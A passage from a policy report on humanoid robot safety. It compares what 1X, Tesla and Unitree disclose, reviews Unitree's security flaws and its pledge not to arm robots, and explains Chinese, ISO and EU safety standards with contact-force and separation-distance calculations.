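Under the same terms, 1X limits its total liability to the buyer's deposit, which is $200 for a $20,000 robot, as far as the law allows. These terms cover an order for a robot the customer does not have yet, and an injured guest would not have signed them, which makes the cap less worrying. 1X shows buyers separate Terms of Sale when they pay, and those may contain warnings and different limits. A web search in early December 2026 found neither the Terms of Sale nor a manual for NEO, where one would most expect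 rules about stoves, stairs and small children.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025; version of 27 October) is poorly suited to a home robot. It lists names, payment details and browsing data among the information 1X collects, but not video or sound from NEO. It states that 1X's website is not aimed at children and that the company does not knowingly collect their personal information. But a robot that tidies a family's living room will film the children in it, and the policy does not explain how long 1X keeps such recordings or which employees can watch them.

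1X has made some promises outside its privacy policy. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's FAQ, in which 1X says that it does not sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. If the privacy policy included these promises and the rules on blurring and operator access, customers could more easily hold 1X to them. 1X may have updated the policy since, and it would need to do so before NEO records its first customers.

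### Risks that a home adds

In a factory, the employer can train everyone who works near a robot, mark its area on the floor and have an engineer assess the whole installation. At home, a family has an app instead, and the people around the robot may include a grandfather with dementia or a visitor who has never seen one. According to 1X's product page, NEO's voice interface gives access to all its features without a phone or other device. This is convenient, but a six-year-old can also talk to the robot, and 1X does not list separate permissions for children among NEO's features.

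Agility and Boston Dynamics protect people mainly by keeping them at a distance from the robot, which is of little use in a home. A robot with Atlas's two-metre boundary could hardly work in a small kitchen. A home robot has to work within reach of people, some of whom will hug it or try to climb it. Their safety therefore has to depend mainly on limits on force and speed, and those limits have to suit a child, whose head may be level with the robot's hands. The international standard for personal care robots addresses this kind of contact, but 1X does not mention certification to it on NEO's product page.

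Homes also change more from day to day. An engineer can approve Digit for one production line because the line looks much the same every day, but a home may have a candle on the table one day and a cat asleep on the stairs the next. Nobody can assess every such situation beforehand, so the robot needs enough semantic safety to recognise dangers and a body that does little harm when it misses one.

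People worry most about remote access to NEO, with some reason. 1X advertises that owners can pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. Someone who stole the owner's password, or a former partner who still had access to the account, might be able to do the same. Fortune has reported that one man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. An intruder could use a vacuum to spy on a family, but with NEO they might also be able to open the front door, which 1X lists among the things the robot can do from the first day.

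1X may soon connect its NEO robot to more of the house. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a separate NEO head that could sit on a mantelpiece and control other devices. If the head and the robot shared an account, one stolen password could give an attacker access to both.

### What Tesla has said about Optimus

Tesla has begun making Optimus on its production line in Fremont, California. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Elon Musk said customer shipments could be ready in 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports from the same earnings call that outside customers should get their first robots around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or continuous. Musk said Tesla first had to improve the AI, the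 electromechanical design and the reliability, so that the robot doesn't wear out after a month.

These come close to conditions for sale, but they concern whether Optimus works, not whether it is safe. The two overlap. Tesla's engineers are still worried about the reliability of custom gears, and a gear that fails while an arm is holding a heavy part overhead endangers whoever is underneath. But a robot can be durable and skilful and still hit people. Neither Owens nor Lambert reports a limit on force, a stopping distance or a test result that Optimus must meet before Tesla delivers it.

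Tesla's own employees may face these risks well before any customer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the company was already making several hundred robots a week in September, although their hands broke and their AI could not generalise to new tasks. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy because, unlike with its cars, it has no large fleet in use to collect data.

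The academy could produce unusually good safety evidence. If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, they would reach three million hours in 30 days. A month without a dangerous failure would then show with 95% confidence, by the same rule that applied to Digit's 65,000 hours, that the rate was below one in a million per hour, the limit for performance level d. Tesla would have to record every failure, keep the safety system unchanged throughout the month, and trigger the protective functions regularly, because operating hours with no people nearby don't test whether a robot stops for a person.

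Tesla already publishes this kind of information about its cars. It reports how far they travel between crashes when drivers use its assistance software. It also writes emergency response guides, which show rescue crews how to immobilise a car, disconnect the high-voltage system and handle a battery fire. A guide for its Cybercab robotaxi has to do this for a car with no driver to ask. A guide for Optimus would have to answer different questions, such as whether a robot lying on someone may suddenly try to stand up, and whether cutting the power to a standing robot will make it fall. Tesla could write that guide before it delivers the first robot, although it would be unreasonable to expect documentation as thorough as that for cars, because carmakers work under detailed safety laws and have had decades to develop theirs, while Optimus is not yet on sale.

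### Why xAI's framework does not cover Optimus

The August 2025 version of the risk management framework from xAI, Musk's AI company, deals mainly with malicious use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and with loss of control over AI. It sets numerical conditions for release, which few companies do. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests. However, the tests score written answers, so they don't measure whether a robot would stop for a toddler.

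The framework also binds only xAI. Lambert reports that on the October call Musk discussed problems with Tesla's AI architecture and putting Tesla's AI5 chip into Optimus. Those remarks do not establish whether the robot will use any of xAI's models. If Tesla used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to talk to people or plan tasks, xAI's tests would provide some evidence about that part of the system. But Tesla might train the model further for robot work, which can weaken its refusals, and would connect it to a body that xAI had not tested. Sharing a chief executive with xAI makes it easier for Tesla to adopt xAI's rules, but Tesla would have to publish its own commitment before outsiders could hold it to those rules.

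### The two companies' answers to the eight questions

The answers for 1X come from its product page (excluding the FAQ), launch statement, factory update, pre-order terms and privacy policy, and from searches in early December 2026. The answers for Tesla come from press coverage of its production in September 2026 and its October earnings call. They do not draw on Tesla's annual report, later filings, master plan or website, so "not found" for Tesla means only that the information was not found in that coverage.

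| Question | 1X (NEO) | Tesla (Optimus) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe risks | Partly: head impacts, trapped fingers and loss of privacy, without ranking them | Not found |
| 2. Thresholds set in advance | Partly: a head-injury value with no test conditions, none found for AI | Not found |
| 3. Tests and their timing | Partly: durability tests and trials in employees' homes, no schedule found for updates | Not found: Tesla describes the academy as a place for robots to practise |
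| 4. Safeguards tied to results | Not found | Not found |
| 5. Stopping or withholding a product | Not found: customers wait until NEO is "ready", which 1X does not define | Not found: customers wait for better hands, durability and AI, with no stated safety condition |
| 6. Theft and takeover | Partly: operators need the owner's approval, nothing found on stolen accounts or tampered updates | Not found |
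| 7. Responsibility and outside review | Not found | Not found |
| 8. Results and revisions | Not found: 1X gives a count of test cycles but no failures, falls or injuries | Not found |

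## Unitree, Chinese standards and the pledge not to arm robots

Chinese companies already ship humanoids by the thousand, while outside customers are still waiting for Tesla's Optimus. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Five companies accounted for 86% of them. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000, followed by Galbot, UBTech and Leju Robotics. All five are Chinese (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*).

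Other counts differ. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) relies on an estimate by Smart Analytics Global, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports a figure from the research firm IDC. The firms may define a humanoid differently, and it is unclear whether IDC counted robots from Chinese makers or robots shipped within China. On any of these counts, a new humanoid in a workplace is probably Chinese.

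Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016. Security researchers have repeatedly tested its robots. Unitree is the only one of the five companies to have signed a 2022 pledge by six robot makers not to arm their machines.

### What Unitree tells buyers and investors

Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 (Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*). A university laboratory often buys a robot to write its own control software for it. If a student's new walking program makes the robot lurch sideways, Unitree's factory tests will not have covered that movement. Limits that a customer's software cannot switch off, such as a cap on joint speed, therefore matter more for Unitree than for 1X, which supplies the software along with the robot.

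The table of contents in Unitree's draft prospectus of May 2026 has a heading for workplace safety and environmental protection but none for product or AI safety. This is weak evidence about what Unitree's engineers do, since safety engineering could easily be part of product development. Still, investors might have expected a section on product safety, because one serious injury could cost the company a good deal. Unitree planned to spend the proceeds of its share sale on AI models, robot bodies, new products and a factory. It also told investors about breakthroughs in its humanoids' resistance to impacts and falls, but a robot that survives a fall can still injure someone it lands on.

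Unitree also warns investors that competition may force it to lower its prices. A separate safety computer or a better sensor for detecting people adds to the cost of every robot, and a buyer comparing prices can't easily see the benefit.

In October 2026 the company asked customers to refrain from "using the robot in a hazardous manner", according to WorldNetDaily's *‘Terrifying capabilities’* (2026). This wording is vague enough to cover anything from practising kicks near a child to mounting a gun. A request is also weaker than a binding term of sale, such as Boston Dynamics' ban on harming or intimidating people.

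### Security flaws and what Unitree fixed

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a Unitree robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, and gave an attacker complete control. An infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range without further action by the attacker. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

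The security company Alias Robotics found that all G1 robots, along with other Unitree models, shared one built-in encryption key, so anyone who obtained it from one robot had it for the rest. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that Alias also raised concerns about data going to China. But Unitree said, according to Pandaily, that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. A buyer would have to monitor the robot's network traffic to find out which account is right.

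Unitree responded quickly to the public disclosure in September. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). But PC Gamer quotes Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, as claiming that Unitree had "simply ignored prior security disclosures and repeated outreach attempts", and that other manufacturers do the same. He sells robot security, so he has an interest in making the industry look careless. If he is right, Unitree acted only when publicity forced it to, which gives researchers little reason to report flaws privately.

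In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed more flaws, including two separate ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that is popular with developers. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use one of them to reach the computer that controls the robot's walking, and might then be able to make the robot fall on someone.

Laflamme said that Unitree had fixed another weakness, in how its cloud service checks who owns a robot. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm from Unitree's guidance which software version fixed the two new flaws. Software companies normally publish a notice that lists the affected and repaired versions. Without one, a laboratory could install every available update and still not know whether its G1s were safe.

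### China's 2026 standard system

On 28 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. The system is a plan that sorts existing and future standards into six parts. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users, including Unitree and AgiBot, helped develop it, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*.

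| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Common foundations | Shared terms and five levels of robot intelligence |
| Intelligent computing | AI models such as VLAs, their training data, privacy and cybersecurity |
| Limbs and components | Motors, hands, touch sensors and the connections between parts |
| Complete machines | Whole-body stability, walking, power and time between failures |
| Safety and ethics | Functional safety, interaction with people, privacy, and priority for humans in public or shared spaces |
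| Applications and services | Performance in settings such as factories, hospitals, elder care and homes |

The safety part covers the right subjects, but Robot Today's summary contains no limits on force, speed or distance. "Priority for humans" is easy to apply when a robot has to step aside for a nurse in a corridor, but harder when stepping aside means leaving a patient without support. Engineers can't test a robot against the rule until someone specifies what it should do in such cases, and the standards under this plan would be the place to do that.

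The five intelligence levels, which Robot Today compares to the levels for self-driving cars, resemble the capability levels in a frontier AI safety framework. If China required an independent stop function for every robot at level 3 or above, for example, that level would work as a capability threshold. Robot Today describes the level only as a property of the robot, which stays the same wherever the robot works, whereas international standards for industrial robots assess the robot together with its task and workplace. Intelligence is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a strong robot that understands very little may be more dangerous than a weaker, more intelligent one.

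It is unclear how far the system binds companies, which depends on whether each standard in it is mandatory or recommended. Chinese law requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, but recommended standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. If the safety standards were only recommended, a robot maker could put them off while following the component standards, which help it buy compatible motors.

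The companies that have to follow the standards also help to write them. In November 2025 the ministry named Wang Xingxing vice chair of its committee for humanoid standards, according to Sun. Agility and Boston Dynamics similarly help to write international standards for walking robots, and few people outside such companies know how the machines fail. Sun is more concerned about other members of the committee, which include an institute of a large defence company and universities with military ties. Sun argues that military requirements will probably end up in the standards, but gives no example of this happening.

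Five Shanghai industry organisations, including the Shanghai Law Society, had already published more general governance guidelines for humanoid robots in July 2024, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. They called on makers to ensure that their robots do not threaten human safety and that they protect human dignity. They also asked for risk warnings, emergency response procedures and training for users in ethical and lawful use. The organisations have no power to punish a maker that ignores the guidelines. But the call for emergency procedures is more concrete than most of what humanoid companies promise, because an outsider could ask to see the procedures.

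### What the six companies promised in 2022

The pledge not to arm robots came from the industry itself. On 6 October 2022 Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) published the letter and named the signatories: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They were reacting to people who had put weapons on commercially available robots and publicised the results. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies make four promises:

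- They will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics.
- They will not support others in doing so.
- They will carefully review customers' intended uses "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The companies add that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This mainly seems to reassure armies and police forces that the signatories do not object to their existing equipment. It also allows unarmed police work. Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter* reports that Boston Dynamics supports using its four-legged Spot to inspect unexploded ordnance and suspicious packages.

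The companies open the letter by warning that untrustworthy people could use robots to invade civil rights or to threaten and intimidate others, but all four promises concern weapons. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) alleges that Unitree supplied robots to Chinese police for monitoring and surveillance. Even if it did, that would not break the pledge.

The letter provides for no inspections, public reports or penalties. Its signatories wrote that their commitment alone was not enough and asked for laws against misuse. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that "we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the robots.

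### Armed Unitree robots before and after the pledge

Before it signed the pledge, Unitree knew that it could lose track of its robots. In August 2022, Russian media showed its four-legged Go1 carrying a rocket launcher. Unitree replied that its products were for civilian use only. It said it could not trace the robot's origin and blamed resellers for this (South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*).

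In December 2022, two months after the pledge, procurement documents from North University of China described its purchase of Unitree equipment as being for "weapon science and technology". This case bears most directly on the promise to review customers. Kharon, a firm that investigates sanctions and security risks, found the documents while reviewing Unitree's sales to universities. At least eight of the university customers it identified hold licences for classified defence work. It is unclear from Kharon's account whether Unitree saw the documents or dealt with North University directly. If Unitree did, a careful review should have stopped the sale or at least raised questions.

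Several armed Unitree robots have since appeared in public. Michael Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Chinese state television had shown a modified robot from Unitree's B1 series firing a mounted assault rifle. In July 2025, a vocational college in Chongqing showed a military training exercise with two armed Unitree robots, one of which fired a rocket across an athletics field. In autumn 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 and tested firing it remotely. All of these robots had four legs, and none of these reports describes an armed Unitree humanoid.

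Unitree says it does not sell to China's military. In August 2025 it stated that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. It called itself a civilian company again in January (Unitree, 2026). The known facts are consistent with these statements. Kharon could not establish how the Chinese army obtained its robots. Sun, who is very critical of the Chinese system, thinks Unitree "isn't really lying" and that the army gets the technology through universities and state programmes without needing the company's consent.

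Chinese law may also prevent Unitree from disclosing military use of its robots. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, told Kharon that under rules from March 2025 the company could not legally disclose details of how the army uses them. The pledge is voluntary and depends on its six signatories to report breaches, which Unitree may be unable to do.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese companies that it says support China's military. Stan (2026) reports in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* that the list had 188 names. Martina explains that the listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but is not a sanction. The Pentagon called Unitree a contributor to China's defence industrial base. That is a much broader charge than arming robots, so the listing does not show that Unitree broke its pledge.

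There is less on record about the other signatories, apart from the ban on weapons in Boston Dynamics' terms of sale. ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, still had the letter on its website in July 2026 under the title *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*.

### Companies that want military customers

Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up that builds a humanoid called Phantom, has openly sought military uses for it. Its founders argue that robots should take over dangerous missions from soldiers. Foundation is not one of the six signatories, so it is not breaking a promise, and its argument has some merit, since losing a robot to a mine is far better than losing a person. But an army that risks only machines may be more willing to send them into a house, where a mistake could harm the family inside.

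Companies that openly supply militaries usually know who their customers are, which gives them an advantage over Unitree. Ghost Robotics, an American company, has shipped about 1,000 of its four-legged Vision 60 robots, mostly to military and government customers, according to Martina. Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, said that Ghost sold only to the United States and allied governments but would not dictate how they used the robots. Unitree opposes military use of its robots but has little control over who ends up with them.

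### How well the pledge works against misuse

The pledge works reasonably well as a promise about the six companies' own conduct. None of the reports above shows a signatory mounting a weapon on a robot or helping someone else do so. The pledge is weak as a policy against misuse by customers, because a buyer can resell a Go1 or bolt a rifle onto it, and the maker may first learn of this from television coverage.

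A robot maker could keep some control after the sale by building in a remote shutdown or an expiring licence like the one for Spot, which might count as one of the "technological features" that the signatories promised to explore. But an attacker could use a remote shutdown link to disable or steer harmless robots. Pandaily reports that attackers once gained control of robots by obtaining the management keys to an outside cloud service that Unitree used for the Go1. An army could probably remove the link anyway.

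The pledge is harder to apply to humanoids. In the letter, the companies write about "the attachment of weaponry", which fits a four-legged robot with a gun on its back. A humanoid with good hands could pick up an ordinary rifle or kitchen knife without being modified. The maker would have to decide whether its software should refuse to grip certain objects, and in which situations, since a kitchen robot needs to hold a knife. Reviewing the customer's plans at the time of sale does not solve this semantic safety problem.

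The signatories could make their third promise much easier to check by publishing how many orders they refused each year and why. A company that had refused none in four years would need to explain that record.

### Unitree's answers to the eight questions

These answers draw on the 2022 letter, Unitree's public statements, the opening chapters and table of contents of its draft prospectus, and coverage up to early December 2026. They do not cover Unitree's manuals or terms of use, where rules about distance from people would normally appear, so "not found" applies only to the material listed. The searches also left out the safety documents of AgiBot, UBTech and XPeng, so nothing here is evidence for or against those companies. This is a considerable gap because AgiBot ships more humanoids than Unitree and UBTech has launched a brand for home robots.

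1. Severe risks: partly. Unitree named weaponization as a risk when it signed the letter. It has also acknowledged security flaws, but it does not rank the injuries that a humanoid could cause.
2. Thresholds set in advance: not found. The promise not to arm robots is a fixed rule and does not depend on what a robot can do.
3. Tests and their timing: not found. Outside researchers carried out the security tests described above.
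4. Safeguards tied to results: not found. Unitree repaired flaws after researchers had published them, but it has not committed to a deadline for repairs.
5. Conditions for stopping or withholding a product: partly. Unitree promised to review customers' plans "when possible", which implies that it might refuse a sale. It has not said what would lead it to refuse one, or to recall a robot with a serious security flaw.
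6. Protection from theft and takeover: partly. Unitree announced fixes in 2025 and stopped using the cloud service behind the Go1 incident. The flaws disclosed in August 2026 had no confirmed repaired version at the end of that month.
7. Responsibility and outside review: not found. No named person answers for product safety in this material, and the letter provides for no outside check.
8. Results and revisions: partly. Unitree has publicly acknowledged several security incidents. It has published no figures on falls or injuries in this material, although with more than 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 it could probably collect more of this data than any American maker.

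## Safety standards and laws that apply to humanoid robots

No published international safety standard covers a walking humanoid as a whole. Makers have to combine standards for factory arms, driverless trucks and service robots, none of which covers everything a humanoid does. China may be the first to fill this gap, within its own borders. Xinhua (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the country's industry ministry invited comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on humanoids' ethics, mechanical safety and electrical safety.

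Most standards are voluntary, but customers write them into contracts, and inspectors and courts use them to judge what a careful company would have done.

### What the existing standards leave out

Factories rely mainly on ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tools, fences and sensors around it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) found that the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and extends the risk assessment to reasonably foreseeable misuse.

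According to the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions, the new edition also divides robots into two classes. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only performance level b, which allows up to ten times the failure rate of level d, the level Agility reports for Digit's safety computer. All other robots must meet stricter requirements, which clearly apply to a humanoid that can lift a 30-kilogram part.

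Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes mobile platforms, remotely operated arms and household consumer products (ISO, 2025). Agility's claim that it built Digit to comply with ISO 10218 may well be true, but a customer can learn little from it about how safe Digit is when it walks. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers mobile machines but not ones that balance. In 2025, the British trade association MTA circulated a proposal for a new standard, citing these gaps as the reason.

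The main standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. Its revision will cover service robots in personal and commercial use and set requirements for physical contact between robots and people. According to a standards catalogue, ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
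|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Walking, homes, services open to the public | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, and service robots generally once revised | Industrial and medical robots | 2014 edition, with a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
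| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Homes, public places, robots steered entirely by an operator | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The standards that apply to a robot therefore depend on where it works as well as on its design. If Agility moves a Digit from a warehouse to a shop full of customers, ISO 13482 applies instead of the industrial standards. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards also overlook people who have had no training with robots. That gap is much more serious in a home than in a factory.

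### How hard a robot may touch a person

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO has since moved its content into Part 2 of ISO 10218. The specification allows two main ways to protect someone near a moving robot. The robot can stay far enough away to stop before it reaches the person, or it can limit its force so that any contact does no serious harm.

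For the second method, the specification sets a maximum force for each part of the body, based on the force at which adult volunteers began to feel pain. When a robot presses on or traps someone, the limit is 140 newtons for the chest and hand, 130 for the skull and 65 for the face. A brief bump to the chest or hand may reach twice that force. The specification gives no such allowance for the head, which a robot should avoid hitting at all.

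Engineers then convert the force into a speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the inputs, which are the force limit F, the stiffness k of the body part, and the effective masses of the robot (m_r) and of the body part (m_h). The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk), where μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

This is the spring model solved for speed. The same model shows why Figure's padding reduces the force of a blow less than one might expect.

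Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms bumps someone's chest. The specification treats the chest as having a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. With a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 0.63 metres a second, which is slow but usable. If all 129 kilograms of Digit 5 walked into the same chest as one rigid mass, the speed limit would fall to about 0.32 metres a second, roughly a quarter of normal walking speed. This is a rough estimate, because a real robot would bend and might have padding, but it helps explain why Agility wants Digit 5 to keep its distance from people.

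Robert Gruendel alleged that Figure's robot hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. If he based this on the above limits for pressing on the skull or chest, the force would be 2,600 to 2,800 newtons, but news reports of his complaint do not give his reference value.

The limits fit homes less well than factories. They are based on data from adults, while a home robot may bump into a toddler or a frail grandparent. An ISO working group is working on biomechanical data and ways to validate contact limits. The force limits also assume fairly blunt surfaces. A knife can cut someone at a force far below 140 newtons, so a humanoid that passes a contact test with empty hands may fail when it is holding a knife.

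### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

There are three categories of machine stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop, which Digit uses, cuts power only after the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 is the traditional last resort because it needs no software, and a machine without power usually cannot start moving again by itself.

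A walking humanoid can't safely use a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, because it would topple within a second or so. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety standards assume a machine fails into a passive, harmless state.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured how much of the problem existing methods can solve. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up and drop a small cube in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. If a person broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety computer sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. If the connection failed, the robot also stood still and could not restart without a manual reset.

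In a Siemens system for ordinary machines, comparable to the humanoid's stop system, the parts that detect a problem and decide to stop have a combined dangerous failure rate of about six per billion hours. The Siemens system then cuts the power with two heavy-duty switches, whose reliability engineers can also calculate. In the humanoid, the stop command instead goes to an ordinary Linux computer and Unitree's own balancing software, and neither has a known failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore could not assign a performance level to the complete stop function, although almost all the equipment outside the robot could have qualified for the highest level.

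Digit's safety computer meets performance level d, but a customer should ask whether that rating also covers the software that keeps Digit upright while it stops. If it covers only the computer that sends the stop command, the robot could receive the command and still fall over.

One possible remedy is a second AI model that continuously predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, and intervenes before the robot reaches a position where it can't. Ding and colleagues discuss such a system. It could prevent many falls, but it produces a probability rather than the guarantee that certifiers ask for.

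### The draft standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap for factories and warehouses. It covers dynamically stable industrial robots, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). National standards bodies comment on such a draft before a wider vote, so its requirements may still change a good deal.

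The ISO standard has a narrow scope, excluding homes, workplaces that the public can freely enter, and hazardous loads such as molten metal and acids. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so a company that steers its humanoids by remote control could not rely on it. A separate Part 2 will cover how to integrate these robots into a particular workplace. Without it, customers will have no standard for the layout around the robot.

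ISO gives no publication date for the standard. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end around mid-2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027. If both schedules hold, the first humanoids meant to work without barriers will be on sale before the standard for them is published.

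According to Novanta, the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. But a requirement could end up as "the robot shall stop safely" with no maximum time, distance or failure rate, leaving each manufacturer to decide what counts as safe.

### How far away people have to stay

If a robot protects people by keeping its distance, engineers have to calculate how much distance it needs. The person keeps walking while the robot notices them and stops, and the robot may keep moving too. The minimum separation is

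S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + margins

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the system needs to react, T_s the time the robot needs to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has moved it into a binding annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. Engineers still use the same terms. For example, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses them to set the size of a robot's stop zone.

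The table compares a robot that is safe once it stands still, after 0.4 seconds, with one that is safe only once it has lowered itself to the floor, after 1.5 seconds. In both cases, a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the standard assumption for an adult, towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.2 metres while stopping. The values are illustrative and do not describe a particular product.

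| Part of the distance | Standing still (0.4 s) | Lowering itself (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.80 m | 2.56 m |
| Robot's movement while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total before margins | 1.10 m | 2.86 m |

The margins allow for a hand that reaches past the sensor's view and for errors in measuring where the person and robot are. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used margins totalling 0.12 metres for a small fixed arm. A humanoid that detects people with its own moving cameras would probably need larger margins.

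Slowing the robot down, the usual way to shorten the distance, hardly helps if the robot has to lower itself. Even a robot that was standing still when it detected the person would need 2.56 metres, because the person's movement accounts for nearly all of the distance. The maker has to make the descent faster, detect people earlier, or show that standing still is safe enough. The last option is the most attractive commercially, but it depends on the balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established.

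Atlas begins to react at two metres, which is enough for the first robot in the table but not for the second. The second robot would also be very inconvenient in a warehouse with three-metre aisles, because it would have to sit down almost every time a worker passed.

Engineers can adjust the separation distance continuously instead of using a fixed circle. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, the stop zone grew when the robot moved faster and shrank when it slowed, and production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions, a fairly modest slowdown. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the distance into the robot's controller, which predicts how close the person could get before the robot stops. But the method assumes that the robot brakes at a constant rate. A humanoid may have to finish its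 step before stopping, and that step may take it towards the person.

### European Union law

EU safety law covers humanoid robots mainly as machines. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the maker must assess its risks, keep technical records and declare that it meets the regulation's safety requirements. For most machines, the maker can do this without an outside check.

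The regulation requires an independent body to assess any machine learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. Digit 5's AI for detecting people is an obvious candidate, because the robot depends on it to stop. A VLA that only moves the arms would probably not need this assessment, even though it could carry hot oil over a child. The maker would still have to include that danger in its general risk assessment.

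The term "self-evolving" is open to interpretation. A maker could argue that its detection network doesn't evolve because it stopped learning when it left the factory. A regulator could reply that the network's behaviour came from machine learning and that the maker keeps updating it. Whether an outsider examines one of the robot's most important safety functions depends on which interpretation is adopted.

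The regulation also requires these systems to stay within their defined task and movement space. Makers must enable the recording of safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. The limit on tasks is awkward for a company like 1X, which wants NEO to attempt any request. The records would help investigators find out whether a robot failed to detect a person or detected them but failed to stop.

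It is less certain how the regulation applies to humanoids in the home. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a maker might argue that a home humanoid is one. However, Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists both the old directive and the new regulation as legislation related to the service robot standard, which suggests that standards bodies regard such robots as machinery.

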